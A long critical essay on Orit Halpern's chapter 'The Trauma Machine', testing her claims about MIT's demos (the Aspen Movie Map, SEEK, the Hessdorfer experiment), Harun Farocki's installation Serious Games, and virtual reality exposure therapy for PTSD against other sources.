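# Orit Halpern's "The Trauma Machine" on demos, simulation and immersive military technology

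## The chapter, its argument and the film it starts from

Orit Halpern's *The Trauma Machine* (2015) is a fifteen-page essay on immersive technology, meaning simulated places that a person enters through a screen or headset and that change as the person acts. It focuses on the demo, a working display of an unfinished technology, meant to show what that technology could become. Halpern, a historian of computing and design, argues that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) made the demo into a way of knowing the world and remaking it, and that a present-day treatment for traumatised soldiers takes its form from their work. Her account of MIT's planners draws on *Beautiful Data*, her longer history of vision and reason, published a year earlier.

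The essay appeared in July 2015 as the third chapter of *Alleys of Your Mind*, a collection from the German publisher meson press. In the introduction, the editor, philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli, suggested that someone might one day retell twentieth-century thought and its intelligent machines as a search for a positive definition of error, abnormality, trauma and catastrophe. On this view, breakdowns are more than faults to remove, because they belong to the history of how minds and machines came to work as they do. Halpern's chapter fits this programme in that it discusses machines that treat trauma and argues that machines also produce it.

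### The argument in six steps

The treatment, virtual reality exposure therapy, is for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a lasting condition that can follow a violent or life-threatening event. The patient revisits the memory while wearing a headset, and the therapist adjusts the simulated scene. Halpern moves between this therapy, the history of computing and a work of art, and she does not number her claims. In order, they are roughly as follows.

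1. Soldiers meet much the same software before combat and after it. The programs that train them for battle look "strikingly similar" to those that therapists use on soldiers who come home with PTSD.
2. The therapy treats memory as a circuit. Halpern traces it to Ivan Pavlov's experiments on conditioning in animals and describes its aim as rewiring the link between a stimulus and a response. On her account it does without dialogue, life story or meaning, and the screen simply diverts nervous signals into less troublesome channels.
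3. The form of the therapy descends from demos that the Architecture Machine Group, an MIT research group founded by Nicholas Negroponte, built in the 1970s. Her main case is the Aspen Movie Map, a videodisc system of 1978–79 that let a user "drive" through filmed streets of Aspen, Colorado. She calls it the first responsive environment, a space that senses what its occupants do and changes in reply.
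4. MIT's demos turned social conflict into a case for more computing. In an early one, three African American men from a Boston housing project typed their concerns about the neighbourhood into what they took for a computer, while a hidden person ran the test. Their troubles, Halpern argues, became evidence that such a machine ought to exist.
5. A world that people treat as a demo loses its history, and people in it lose the ability to witness suffering. Each demo refers only to other demos, so there is no longer an event outside them to which anyone could testify.
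6. Criticism, art and science should therefore "make media unstable". They should disturb the smooth fit between screens and nerves, and imagine worlds beyond war and consumption instead of solving problems inside this one.

The first two steps are about the present and the next two about the past. Halpern connects them tentatively, calling the Movie Map "arguably" one of the most important models for the therapy, and a resemblance between two systems is a weaker link than a documented line of descent. A reader could accept all four steps and still doubt the fifth, which is a far larger claim. Halpern writes that the Movie Map "obliterated the possibility of evidence and witnessing altogether", and that demos in general replace the ability to care with an ability to consume and analyse data. A history of videodiscs can't establish that, and she supports it mostly with her reading of a film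 installation, so the film's content matters a good deal.

Step six raises a difficulty because the chapter's abstract describes the demo as a tool meant to make the world unstable, which makes instability both the problem and the remedy. Halpern probably has a consistent view, since she asks critics to detach the demo from its present uses and attach it to "different forms of time and experience", which sounds like a call for different demos, not for an end to demos. But she gives no method, and the installation is her only worked example.

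Halpern's theory relies largely on two terms. The first, machinic vision, means seeing done by or through machines that record a scene, analyse what is in it and simulate new scenes. Film theorists had long insisted that a camera does not see as an eye does, but they had in mind a camera that only recorded. *Eye/Machine*, an earlier work by the maker of the installation, is an example of machinic vision. Metropolis M's *How to Live in a Game* describes its subject as a programmable eye for which looking means recognising likenesses, such as a door, a door handle or a vehicle. Halpern adds that such machines shape how people see, until human vision becomes partly mechanical.

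A dividual is the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's word for a person handled as separable pieces of data, such as a location, a purchase or a pulse rate. A system can act on any of these pieces without the rest. The word plays on "individual", which originally meant "indivisible". Halpern applies it to the user of the Aspen Movie Map, whom she thinks the system treats as units of attention and nervous response. The therapy's Subjective Units of Disturbance Scale, which turns a patient's distress into a number, is another example, though Halpern does not use it. According to Natasha Eves's review *Harun Farocki, Serious Games III (Immersion)* (2018), the film at the centre of Halpern's chapter closes with a definition of this scale.

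### *Serious Games* and Halpern's two readings

That film is one part of *Serious Games*, a four-part installation by Harun Farocki (1944–2014), a German filmmaker who spent much of his career examining how images are used in work and war. Halpern dates it to 2011 in her text and 2001 in her caption. The Museum of Modern Art in New York dates it to 2009–2010 in *Harun Farocki. Serious Games I-IV*. Halpern may have used the year of the museum's own showing, which The Brooklyn Rail reviewed in October 2011 in *One Image Doesn't Take the Place of the Previous One*.

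In the first part, *Watson is Down*, four Marines at a base in the Californian desert sit in a classroom with laptops and play the crew of a tank. Farocki wrote in *Serious Games* (2014) that the landscape on their screens copies the geography of Afghanistan so closely that every tree stands where a real one does, and the vehicle raises more dust where there is less vegetation. The instructor places explosives and insurgents in the simulation, and a sniper shoots the gunner. For *Three Dead*, Farocki filmed an exercise at the same base with some 300 extras playing Afghans and Iraqis in a town made of containers. It looked to him as though someone had modelled reality on a computer animation. *Immersion*, the third part and the earliest, is a twenty-minute double projection about Virtual Iraq, a war-zone simulation that the University of Southern California built to treat PTSD. The last part,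 *A Sun with No Shadow*, sets the pictures used in training beside those used in therapy.

Halpern starts from Farocki's own observation, which is well founded, that the pictures that prepare soldiers for war are "so very similar" to those that go over it afterwards. In a statement for *The Image in Question*, a 2010 exhibition at the Carpenter Center, he and the curator Antje Ehmann went further and called computer animation itself part of the weapon system. But the fourth part of the film centers on a difference between the two programs that Halpern doesn't discuss. The therapy program is somewhat cheaper than the training program, and nothing in it casts a shadow. Eves takes the smaller budget as a sign that the military puts training ahead of recovery. This complaint about neglect fits poorly with Halpern's picture of one seamless apparatus that conditions soldiers before and after battle,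 since an army intent on conditioning its veterans might have spent more on the therapy program.

Halpern reads *Immersion* twice. At the start of the chapter she describes a soldier in a headset who relives the killing of a comrade in Iraq. From this she draws a claim about where trauma comes from: in Farocki's scene it does not arrive from an outside world, because the system generates it in the channel between the screens and the nervous system. (On the next page she says that the therapy aims at "revisiting" and rules out "reliving", which sits awkwardly with her own description of the man.)

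Halpern returns to the scene at the end of the chapter. The soldier talks for about a minute and a half. He is driving through the desert on a beautiful evening, and the quiet worries him. The second screen shows a road winding through an orange and pink sunset. He hears shooting but sees nobody. Then a missile comes, there is an explosion in front of the jeep, and he looks down and realises what has happened to his "buddy". Viewers hear each event slightly before they see it, and Halpern bases her conclusion on this delay. She argues that it lets viewers feel empathy for the soldier without identifying with him. They share a memory that is out of step with the images, and so they notice that the apparatus is conditioning them too. In her view, this is how Farocki recovers the histories of race, violence and war that demos leave out.

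The delay may have a practical cause. In Sarah Mendelsohn's account in *Serious Sun* (2015), a therapist sits at a computer during the scene, looks back and forth between the man and her monitor, and controls the images in his goggles. She has to hear about an explosion before she can set one off. Farocki edited the two channels and could presumably have closed the gap, so Halpern may well be right about its effect in a gallery. But the delay most likely comes from the therapist listening to the man, which is odd for a therapy that supposedly has no use for dialogue.

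### The man in the headset

Farocki filmed *Immersion* at a workshop, not during actual treatment. The university's Institute for Creative Technologies ran the workshop for therapists at Fort Lewis, an army base in Washington State. According to FACT's exhibition text *Immersion (2009)*, filming took two days and the sessions were role plays. In Eves's account of the film, a civilian therapist first demonstrates the new features of Virtual Iraq, including its sound effects. Army therapists then try it on each other, one in the headset and one at the controls. In the long final session, a man named Kevin, whom Eves identifies as another civilian therapist, plays a patient. The head-tracking fails during his turn, so the picture fixes on the ground or spins into the sky, but he carries on without a break. When he finishes, he smiles, an unseen audience applauds, and he jokes that some of the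 nausea was real.

Accounts differ on who was speaking and from what experience. MoMA describes military psychologists demonstrating the program on colleagues, who recount traumatic wartime experiences. Mendelsohn took both performers for employees of the game company and noted that viewers never learn whether the man had served. Eves allows that his performance "may not be false". The story could therefore be Kevin's own, one he had heard from patients, or an invention. The film philosopher D. N. Rodowick wrote in *Artforum*, in a line Eves quotes, that viewers turn out to have been watching "an actor simulating reactions to a simulation". "Actor" is imprecise if it suggests a hired performer, but these writers agree that the session was a demonstration.

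This information was already public when Halpern wrote. Metropolis M had explained the role play in 2009, and Rodowick's essay came out in February 2015, five months before her chapter. Halpern does not mention the role play, and nobody seems to have raised the omission in print. The collection has drawn little published response, and Eves, writing about the same film three years later, does not cite the chapter.

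Halpern's remarks about empathy can be defended as a description of the film's effect on its viewers, which doesn't require a real veteran. The rest of her reading is harder to defend this way. She writes that in this scene "the soldier remembers the event of the killing of his comrade", and the memory has to be real because her closing argument contrasts one person's actual past with a medium that has no past. If Kevin was acting, the gallery audience shared no soldier's memory and witnessed no death at second hand. Halpern offers the scene as the exception to the world of demos, but it was itself a demo, put on to show therapists what a product could do.

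Halpern's claim that demos remove the ability to care is also doubtful, because people who watched this one did care. Melissa Gronlund, who reviewed the London showing for the online art publication Rhizome, wrote of empathy with the soldier, both for what he went through in Iraq and for having to relive it. For her, the work became a lesson in economics only after it emerged that the therapy was "fake" and the audience were would-be buyers. A critic who saw the installation in Berlin admitted in Rhizome's *At Our Expense* to the same confusion between the staged and the real. Farocki reported, in a passage that Eves cites, that even the army press officer who allowed the shoot believed that the "patient" was describing his own experience. The press officer is the most important case because he probably formed this belief at the workshop, where Farocki's editing could not have influenced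 him.

These reports suggest a narrower and perhaps more troubling claim than Halpern's, that a demo can make people feel real concern for a sufferer who may not exist, without their being able to tell whether he does. Her opening remark about trauma made inside the channel is hard to accept of a veteran whose friend actually died, but it is almost literally true of Kevin's session if he invented the story. The scene also reverses the Boston experiment in her fourth step, where a hidden person played the machine for real tenants. At Fort Lewis, a therapist played the patient, and the machine was real, though faulty. Halpern's case that the demo is a powerful way of producing belief would have been stronger if she had used the role play.

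It would still have been a case about demos. Clinicians in training play patients for one another without a computer, and nobody concludes that real patients have no memories. The film also gives reason to doubt that the software persuaded the audience. Farocki complained that most of what he shot on his first trip to Fort Lewis was useless, because the therapists acted half-heartedly and some chewed gum. Those sessions used the same program and convinced no one. In Kevin's session the program broke down and the audience believed him anyway, which suggests that he and his story persuaded them.

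Farocki's reason for filming a role play does not support Halpern's claim that the loss of witnessing comes from the form of the medium. According to Mendelsohn, he had planned in 2008 to film therapy sessions with veterans of Iraq, but the army refused him "for ethical reasons". She is suspicious of the refusal and notes that the CBS programme *60 Minutes* did get into sessions with veterans in 2013. She also doubts that anyone could work through a trauma in front of a film crew. Either way, a decision about access kept Farocki from filming a suffering person. Institutions made such decisions long before there were headsets, and they can decide differently for different applicants.

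The content of the simulation supports her fifth step better. Eves observes that Virtual Iraq offered only two locations to fit every patient's memory, that its enemies were racial stereotypes, and that it covered American trauma but ignored everyone else the war had hurt. This objection holds whether the man in the headset is a veteran or a therapist. Iraqis appear in the program as things that happen to an American, and a patient could complete the treatment without anyone asking what happened to the Iraqis. A therapist might fairly answer that the treatment is meant to help the patient, not to record the war. That is a good defence of the therapy, but a therapist who makes it accepts Halpern's point that the images do not serve as testimony.

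The role play also bears on Halpern's last step. Pieter Van Bogaert, a critic for Metropolis M, sees the late discovery that a therapist is playing a soldier as a device in the manner of the playwright Bertolt Brecht. In his view, it briefly distances viewers so that they become more involved afterwards, now aware of the construction. This is very close to what Halpern wants when she asks critics to make media unstable. She finds the disturbance in a delay of about a second between voice and picture, but the smile and the applause are a much larger one.

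## How MIT's demos worked, and whether a demo is a form of knowledge

For Halpern, a demo is a test or a prototype, and so "neither a representation of the real world nor a finalized reality in itself". Anyone can later compare an architect's drawing with the particular building it depicts, but a demo, as she understands it, looks ahead only to the next technical step. She contrasts Le Corbusier and the Bauhaus, who designed whole utopias, with Negroponte's group at MIT, which cared about performance and process. Her main claim is that people who watch a demo see a technology at work before anyone has built it, and come away believing that it ought to exist and that somebody must build it.

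Halpern takes the motto "Demo or Die" from the MIT Media Lab, the successor to Negroponte's group. Stewart Brand, who worked at the lab for three months, explained in *The Media Lab* (1987) that researchers had to show an idea really working, at least once and without fakery, or give up their turn on the equipment. Halpern quotes this rule and puts the motto at the head of each of her three cases, but it doesn't quite fit them. The cases run from about 1970 to 1979, while the lab opened in 1985, and Eckel and Ernst's *TECH* (2023) dates the phrase to the 1980s. A bigger problem is that the first case was a fake, so it would not have counted under the lab's rule.

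### Three men and a hidden person

In the Hessdorfer experiment, three African American tenants typed to what they were led to believe was a computer. Halpern, drawing on Negroponte's book *The Architecture Machine* (1970), calls it the group's first full-fledged demo of computer-aided design. The men lived in Boston's South End, then a poor neighbourhood, and the group also asked them what they wanted planners to take into account. No computer of the time could have handled such a conversation, so a person in another room answered instead. The group deceived the three men but not Negroponte's readers, since the picture that Halpern reproduces from his book shows the hidden person in one corner.

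Negroponte concluded that the men told the machine things they "would probably not have said to another human", least of all to a white planner or politician. To them, he wrote, the machine was neither black nor white and had no prejudices. He also imagined machines everywhere that would look for the one person in a million whose wish differs from the group's, and would serve that wish instead of overruling it. The idea is attractive because a planner who draws up one scheme for thousands of tenants works largely from averages, and can easily miss a tenant with an unusual need. Molly Wright Steenson's *Misfits and architecture machines* describes the systems Negroponte wanted as partners of the resident as well as of the designer, so listening to tenants was part of the plan.

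Halpern reads the same passage as a plan for exploiting difference. Negroponte also wrote there that machines would monitor the body politic's "propensity for change", and she connects this with financial algorithms and smart cities, which profit from variation that nobody can predict. She has a good point, and Negroponte partly saw it, since he mentioned *Brave New World* himself. A machine can find the one person in a million only by watching the other 999,999. Whether that is a service or surveillance depends on who holds the records and what they may do with them, which three typed conversations couldn't show.

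Halpern's larger complaint is that the group answered American racism, a structural problem, with more computing. The experiment partly supports her. If Negroponte was right about the men, they would not speak openly to white officials, and he proposed changing the interface when one could also have changed the officials. But Halpern treats the men as people who talked to a machine, and she doesn't report what they typed either, so their opinions of the South End are missing from her account too.

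### SEEK and its gerbils

For SEEK, the group replaced the tenants with gerbils. It showed the work in *Software*, an exhibition at New York's Jewish Museum that ran from 16 September to 8 November 1970, according to *Exhibiting New Media Art*. A transparent case held the animals and 500 two-inch blocks, and a computer-controlled arm tidied up after them. (Halpern describes the blocks as clear plastic. Brand calls them metallized and Closed Worlds' *SEEK* zinc-plated, so she has probably confused them with the case.)

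If a gerbil had knocked a block slightly askew, the arm straightened it. If the block had moved a long way, the arm set it straight in its new position, on the assumption that the gerbils wanted it there. Halpern writes that the mechanism would gradually "learn" the animals' preferences. That was the ambition, but a cut-off between small and large movements isn't learning. It also can't distinguish a block the gerbils wanted to move from one they knocked aside on their way to food.

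SEEK falls short of Negroponte's own standard. He had argued in *Toward a Theory of Architecture Machines* that when a designer gives a machine step-by-step instructions, the result belongs to the designer. Authorship becomes ambiguous only when the machine has to find its own method. Brand's description suggests that SEEK's arm had been given instructions. Shanken (1998), in *The House That Jack Built*, writes that SEEK responded to the gerbils "at least in theory", and Closed Worlds notes that nobody published any results on what the machine had learned.

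SEEK went badly. Closed Worlds, drawing on an editorial by the art critic Thomas Hess, reports that the gerbils at first rode on the robotic arm and cut paths through the blocks but didn't nest in them. Later Hess saw "ennui" and "terror" in the gerbils and compared them to shipwreck victims. Shanken says they attacked each other. Halpern adds that they got sick, that the machine kept stopping and that the museum almost went bankrupt. Shanken blames the money trouble on the exhibition as a whole, which went far over budget. He also reports that a computer controlling many of the exhibits failed for the first month, though he doesn't say whether SEEK depended on it.

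Halpern also writes of the gerbils' death, which makes "Demo or Die" literal. Shanken mentions no deaths, and neither do the lines from Hess that Halpern and Closed Worlds quote. Hess did tell artists to remember "what happened to four charming gerbils", which could mean that they died. But that remark is weak support for Halpern's conclusion that death had become "the very rationale for increasing the penetration of computing into life".

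Halpern is more convincing about the animals' misery. In her view, the question of whether the animals wanted a home made of blocks never occurred to anybody, and nobody could have put it to them anyway. She seems right that it never occurred to anybody, but the group certainly could have found out, for instance by connecting the case to a quiet one with a tunnel and recording where the gerbils chose to sleep.

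### Driving through Aspen

The Aspen Movie Map was a much better piece of work, and it grew out of a student's idea. In early 1978 an undergraduate, Peter Clay, filmed MIT's corridors for the group's second videodisc demo. Brand says he filmed from a wheelchair. In MIT Media Lab's *Michael Naimark reflects on the Aspen Movie Map*, Naimark, who designed the filming in Aspen, dates it to the fall of 1978 and the winter of 1979, with a brief return in the fall of 1979.

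Andrew Lippman directed the project and described its method in *Movie-Maps* (1980). A truck carried four cameras at right angles to one another, and a trailing "fifth wheel" measured the distance and triggered the shutters every ten feet. Halpern writes that the cameras took an image every foot, but Naimark also gives ten feet, in a description that Domesday86's *The Interactive Movie Map (MIT)* reproduces. The difference matters because a videodisc held 54,000 frames. Each camera took 528 frames per mile at ten-foot intervals and would have taken 5,280 at one-foot intervals.

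| | One frame every ten feet | One frame every foot |
|---|---|---|
| Frames per mile, one camera | 528 | 5,280 |
| Frames per mile, four cameras | 2,112 | 21,120 |
| Miles of street on one disc, all four views | about 25.6 | about 2.6 |
| Speed at ten frames per second | 68 mph | 6.8 mph |

These are upper limits, since the group also needed room for turns, a second season and animation. At one frame per foot, the group would have struggled to fit a town onto a disc, and users could have moved through it no faster than a jog because the system showed at most ten frames per second.

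The system used two disc players. While one showed the street ahead, the other was cued to the turns at the next intersection. When the user asked for a turn, the picture switched to the second player, and the first moved to the start of the new street. Left and right turns were stored end to end on the disc, so the player ran forwards from the join to show one and backwards to show the other. The user sat at a nineteen-inch television with a touch panel and a joystick, and could choose the speed and route, look sideways, and switch between fall and winter with a "season knob". Touching a building stopped the drive and showed what the group had stored "behind" its front, such as a restaurant's menu.

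Halpern is most interested in the combination of street and map. In the group's video, an abstract map hangs in the sky above the road, so the user is "in the local and in the global at once". Lippman describes an animated drive from a raised viewpoint, which he compares to a helicopter tour. He was still investigating a continuous climb from the street to aerial photographs. Halpern thinks moving between these scales trained people to see space as something to manipulate. This is plausible, but she offers no evidence from users.

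The group also had a larger setting for such work, the Media Room, which Halpern describes as having floor-to-ceiling displays, four-channel sound, no visible computer and hardware that cost a few million dollars. Brand adds an Eames chair in the middle. In another demo there, "Put That There", the user moved a ship around a map of the Caribbean by pointing and speaking. Halpern writes that the Movie Map in this room was supposed to be Aspen itself, not a model of it. Her claim that the Movie Map was the first responsive environment is too strong, and elsewhere in the chapter she writes only "one of the first". SEEK, which the group had designed to respond to the gerbils, came eight years earlier.

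Lippman was frank about the illusion's limits. Travel was "somewhat discontinuous", side views appeared with an abrupt cut, and if too much changed between frames, a user could get lost while driving in a straight line. But he hoped for a panoramic version immersive enough to substitute for a first visit, with "compelling visuals that allow no doubts and misinterpretations". Halpern doesn't use this quotation, though it would have suited her argument very well.

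Even so, the design does not support Halpern's claim that the map put an end to evidence and witnessing. Brand recalls short interviews inside some of the buildings and a knob that brought up historical pictures. Lippman calls this stored material the least explored part of the system, with only a few examples, so Halpern might answer that it was decoration. But he also reports that travellers who had driven through the town in the lab later visited Aspen and found the map accurate. The testing was informal and he gives no numbers, but it shows that the map referred to a real place and could have been wrong about it. That is hard to reconcile with Halpern's view that each demo refers only to other demos. The disc has since become a historical document too, and Domesday86, a preservation project, has copied a badly decayed one.

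Race is much harder to find in the Movie Map than in the South End case. Halpern says in her abstract that race and gender play a critical part in how the map conditions its viewers, but she then argues that race, war and the urban crisis fade from view in it. She relies partly on the scholar Aubrey Anable, who connects the map's lone driver with the Nixon-era turn from public programmes to private solutions. That may be right about the mood of the decade, but the absence of these subjects from a map of a ski resort is weak evidence. Gender hardly comes up in any of the three cases.

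### What a demo is evidence of

The designers had a serious argument for working this way. Readers of a paper may not notice that the machine it describes would never run, but someone who has to show the machine to strangers finds out quickly. "We write about what we do," Negroponte told Brand, "but we don't write unless we've done it." Building also produces real knowledge that is hard to foresee at a desk. Lippman's team found that a slow rotation of the camera became a jarring bump once the frames played back faster than the truck had taken them, which the next person to film a street would want to know.

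So a demo can be evidence, but it is hard to say of what. A reasonable test is to ask what could have gone wrong in front of the audience. In the South End, the men could have refused to type, or typed jokes. If Negroponte described their behaviour correctly, the experiment is some evidence, from three people, that tenants will confide in what they take to be a machine. Designers still use hidden operators to study users before anyone pays for the real system. The experiment is not evidence that anyone could build the machine, because a person was doing its work.

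The demo also doesn't show that anyone needed the machine. When Negroponte says "probably," he is comparing a conversation that took place with one he imagined. He would have learned more by sending some tenants to a white planner, others to a Black planner, and others to an anonymous letterbox. The three men actually had a human reader whose race they couldn't see, which a city could have provided in 1970 without a computer. Halpern is right that the demo made a missing technology look necessary, and it did so by leaving out the cheaper alternatives.

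SEEK could fail in public, and it did, which makes it more informative than the South End experiment, though less persuasive. Its failure was evidence against the idea that a machine can infer a creature's wishes from the things the creature bumps into. Even that conclusion is slightly too strong, because without a comparison in which the arm stayed still, nobody can say whether the machine drove the gerbils to fight or whether they would have fought in any small box.

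The best support for Halpern's suspicion of demos is in Brand's book, which she cites for other reasons. Seventeen years after the exhibition, Brand described SEEK by quoting Negroponte, who said the outcome was "a constantly changing architecture" that reflected how the animals used the place. Brand left out the fighting and the breakdowns. People can learn from a public failure only if they remember it, and Brand, a sympathetic chronicler, reported the plan as though it were the result.

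Halpern's view that failure became a reason for more computing is less clearly supported. Brand notes that Negroponte set out in 1964 to build a machine that would help architects, decided that it must first interact well with people, and was still working on that part twenty-three years later. By then the research had nothing to do with architecture. Halpern could call this a programme that no failure can stop, but it could equally be a group dropping what didn't work and keeping what did. A grant application that used SEEK's troubles to ask for money would support her view, but she cites nothing of the kind.

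Honest demos can mislead as well. Halpern introduces Brand as a "computer evangelist", but he wrote several pages on what he called "the dark side of the demos". Visitors saw too much too quickly, he wrote, and "the potential for being bamboozled is total". He warned them about handwaving, the gestures a speaker uses to move from what he can prove to what he imagines. Hackcurio's *Demo Culture* discusses a later case, in which Negroponte threw the XO laptop that his One Laptop per Child project had designed for schoolchildren. The throw was presumably real, but it was evidence only about the laptop's casing. Children could not repair the laptops as the project had promised, most were not very interested in them, and the project did not overhaul education.

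### Cities as test beds

Two years later, Halpern returned to the demo with Gökçe Günel in *Demoing unto Death* (2017), moving from the laboratory to "smart" cities on previously undeveloped land. They write that planners, investors and governments had come to look to infrastructure for profit and for rescue from climate change, energy scarcity and economic collapse.

In 2015 a demo anticipated a technology, but in this article its defining element is that nobody fully specifies the threat, and planners deal with every threat in the same way. Halpern and Günel find that promoters of smart systems rarely distinguish between events as different as the 2008 mortgage collapse and the 2011 Japanese earthquake. The project also stays unfinished, so promoters can always present a failure as a lesson for the next version. Halpern had tried to make this argument with the gerbils in SEEK, but it suits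 a city better. SEEK closed after less than two months, and critics could judge it. A city that is always a test bed, where people try out technology under real conditions, has no closing date, and its residents can't easily leave. A developer could meet the objection by stating in advance which results, by which year, would count as failure.

*The Smartness Mandate*, Halpern's book with Robert Mitchell, extends the criticism from particular cities to "smartness" in general, the ideal of surroundings that automate many human activities and respond in real time. The Media Lab has meanwhile returned to its early work. In *How the Aspen Movie Map changed how we think about navigating* (June 2025), Evers introduced Lippman's reflections on the project and its continuing relevance to how the lab approaches innovation. Halpern's complaint that demos refer only to other demos fits this use of the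 Movie Map better than the map of 1978–79, which people could check against the streets of Aspen.

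## Whether virtual reality therapy bypasses speech and meaning

Halpern's account of the therapy, in her chapter for Pasquinelli's collection, is easier to check than her account of demos, because therapists work from manuals and researchers have compared the results. Prolonged exposure is a therapy for PTSD in which the patient repeatedly revisits the traumatic memory and the situations they avoid. Halpern writes that it is "not based on talk". Virtual reality exposure therapy is much the same treatment with a headset. Halpern thinks the screen re-routes a circuit that runs through the amygdala, a "primitive" part of the brain that, on her account, has learned to react to certain stimuli and communicates badly with the parts that reason. She calls the therapy an "inversion of psychoanalytic principles", because a psychoanalyst and a patient would return to the event together and find a new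 way to tell it.

Halpern herself wavers on this. She first writes that such therapies never pass through consciousness. Ten pages later, she says the headset is meant to reconcile conditioned responses with "higher conscious moral and ethical functions", which would be hard to do without the patient's consciousness.

Halpern cites papers on conditioning and learning for the brain science, but no treatment manual or clinical trial. Her account of the screen relies on the media theorist Pasi Väliaho, who on her reading gives it no representative function at all. She also partly uses Väliaho to interpret Farocki's installation *Serious Games*. He is a less independent source than he appears, because he said in Theory, Culture & Society's *Pasi Väliaho on video games and rhythm* that the installation first inspired his work on video games.

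Halpern's main source on the treatment itself is Marisa Brandt's dissertation, *War, Trauma, and Technologies of the Self* (2013), which traces Virtual Iraq from its design to clinicians' offices. Brandt supports Halpern on one point, calling prolonged exposure primarily behavioural and less concerned with conscious thoughts than with unconscious associations. But she also writes that patients revisit the memory "by narrating it".

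Halpern emphasizes the word "revisit", which she thinks leaves no room for a life story. Brandt explains in a footnote that the therapy's founder and her students said "relive" until about 2010, and changed the word because the patient goes back to the memory without living through the whole experience again. That has nothing to do with whether the patient speaks. Halpern takes "revisit" to mean that the return visit will be "the same" as the first one in the war zone, which is close to the idea the clinicians were trying to drop.

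### How a session goes

Edna Foa, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, began developing prolonged exposure with colleagues in the mid-1980s to treat women who had survived sexual assault. In their theory, a person in danger links everything present, including harmless things, into a "fear structure". In *Simulated war*, an article published three years after the dissertation, Brandt repeats an example she heard at a training session. After a bald man robs a bank at gunpoint, the people who were there may fear guns, banks and bald men. Most go back to the bank, meet other bald men and lose the fears that make no sense. Someone who avoids banks and bald men never learns that they are safe, and stays afraid.

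The standard treatment takes about twelve sessions. The therapist explains this theory and teaches the patient to control their breathing. Between sessions, the patient starts doing things they have been avoiding, such as shopping for groceries or going to a sports event. The central part is imaginal exposure, in which the patient repeatedly recounts the traumatic event aloud, with their eyes closed, in the first person and the present tense. The therapist asks questions such as "What happened next?" or "What are you hearing?" and records the account so the patient can listen to it at home. Garcia, Colombo Eiff and Perez Placencia write in *Si Se Puede* that after recounting the memory, patients also process the thoughts and feelings that go with it, and learn in this way that they can face it.

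In Bravemind, the later version of Virtual Iraq, the patient still tells the story. The therapist tries to match it, choosing from fourteen settings and adding dusk, a passing helicopter, sniper fire or a voice shouting "Go home cowboy". The platform under the patient shakes, and an optional device releases smells such as burning rubber. The patient can use a gamepad to walk around the simulation but controls little else. A person operates the machine, as in the Boston experiment, but the patient knows this.

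The therapist and patient can keep talking through a microphone and earphones. Brandt notes in her dissertation that this weakens the patient's sense of being in the simulated place. A designer who only wanted to stimulate the nervous system might not have accepted that, although a therapist would in any case need to hear if a patient was in trouble.

In a large trial, *Enhancing exposure therapy for posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, Difede, Rothbaum and colleagues (2022) gave patients nine 90-minute sessions. In seven of them, the patient spent 30 to 45 minutes recounting the trauma, then took off the headset and discussed it for another 30. Independent experts checked a sample of sessions and found more than 99 per cent of the essential elements in place. Patients therefore spent at least an hour of each of these seven sessions recounting or discussing what had happened, so it is wrong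 to describe the therapy as "not based on talk".

The claim that therapy bypasses speech and meaning would be slightly more accurate for an older method. Terence Keane, who treated veterans in Mississippi, used a technique in which the therapist described the traumatic scenes in great detail. Foa drew on his work, but she had the patient describe them.

### Terry on the overpass

*Military Utopias of Mind and Machine*, by the anthropologist Emily Cohen Ibañez, gives Halpern more support. Cohen Ibañez drew on a year of research at a veterans' hospital in New York, where she watched a therapist, whom she calls Rainer, and his patient, Terry, re-enact a session with the headset for a National Geographic film crew. Terry rated his anxiety from one to ten.

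Terry's first rating is a one. Rainer has put him at the wheel of a Humvee, but moves him to the passenger seat when Terry objects that he was always the commander and never the driver. As they approach an overpass, Rainer asks for his memories, and Terry explains how a convoy stayed in the centre lane to avoid bombs. They cross with no special effects, and he gives a two. On the next crossing Rainer sets off an explosion that shakes the seat, and Terry still says two. Rainer then adds small-arms fire, a figure on the overpass and more bombs, and tells him to stop moving, as a superior once had. Terry reports "a good three" and says that the repetition, the sound and the seat are getting to him. He swallows and falls silent, then mentions the fine grains of sand and gives a three or a four, and the session ends. When the camera operator asks what the ratings were for, Rainer answers, "It's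 not the number. It's looking at him."

Cohen Ibañez concludes that "Terry speaks, but he does not tell a story." Rainer interrupts before Terry can connect one event to the next, and draws his attention to a number that Rainer then ignores. Like Halpern, Cohen Ibañez contrasts this with psychoanalysis, in which analyst and patient write the story together.

The scene is weaker evidence than it looks. Like Farocki's role play, it was a demonstration for a camera, and Rainer warned everyone beforehand that Terry had come too far in treatment to become properly anxious. Cohen Ibañez also reports no discussion afterwards, although discussion takes up a third of an exposure session in the protocol that Difede and colleagues used. But her view also rests on what she heard from Albert Rizzo, the psychologist who invented Virtual Iraq. He told her that the goal was "extinction", which researchers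 had seen in rats. They taught the rats to fear a light by pairing it with shocks, then exposed them to the light until they stayed calm.

Halpern's best evidence may be a remark by Terry that nobody follows up. He explains that civilians would present themselves as friendly but were not: "You couldn't trust them." This is a judgement about the war and the people who lived where it took place. A therapist interested in meaning might have asked what living with that suspicion had done to him, or whether it was always justified, but Rainer sets off more simulated bombs instead.

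But Rainer's own explanation of the therapy includes interpretation. He compares it to jumping into a cold ocean. The water doesn't get warmer, but the swimmer works out that the cold is bothersome and not deadly, and so stays in. A pure reflex would not require that thought about the water.

### What the story is for

The clinicians disagree about how much the headset changes. Rizzo calls virtual reality "the ultimate Skinner box", after the chamber in which the psychologist B. F. Skinner studied animals, and he values the headset because a therapist can't otherwise know what a patient is imagining. Cohen Ibañez points out that Skinner extinguished behaviour by withholding a reward, not by repeated exposure, so Halpern's choice of Pavlov as the therapy's ancestor is better than Rizzo's choice of Skinner. Foa told Cohen Ibañez that she saw the headset version as a departure from prolonged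 exposure. Difede and colleagues, including Rizzo and Barbara Rothbaum, a former student of Foa's, describe the two treatments as identical in timing and structure apart from the mode of exposure. Halpern's account is closest to how Rizzo talks about virtual reality, and it fits less well when she extends it to Foa's therapy.

In her later article, Brandt rejects the idea that the treatment works without words. She summarises Väliaho's view of it as a tool for rewiring the mind through nonverbal media and replies that patients "do speak". She objects instead to the purpose of that speech. In prolonged exposure, she argues, the therapist wants a detailed account because details provoke more fear, and has the patient repeat it until it becomes "just" a story, without anyone needing to treat it as a source of truth about the war.

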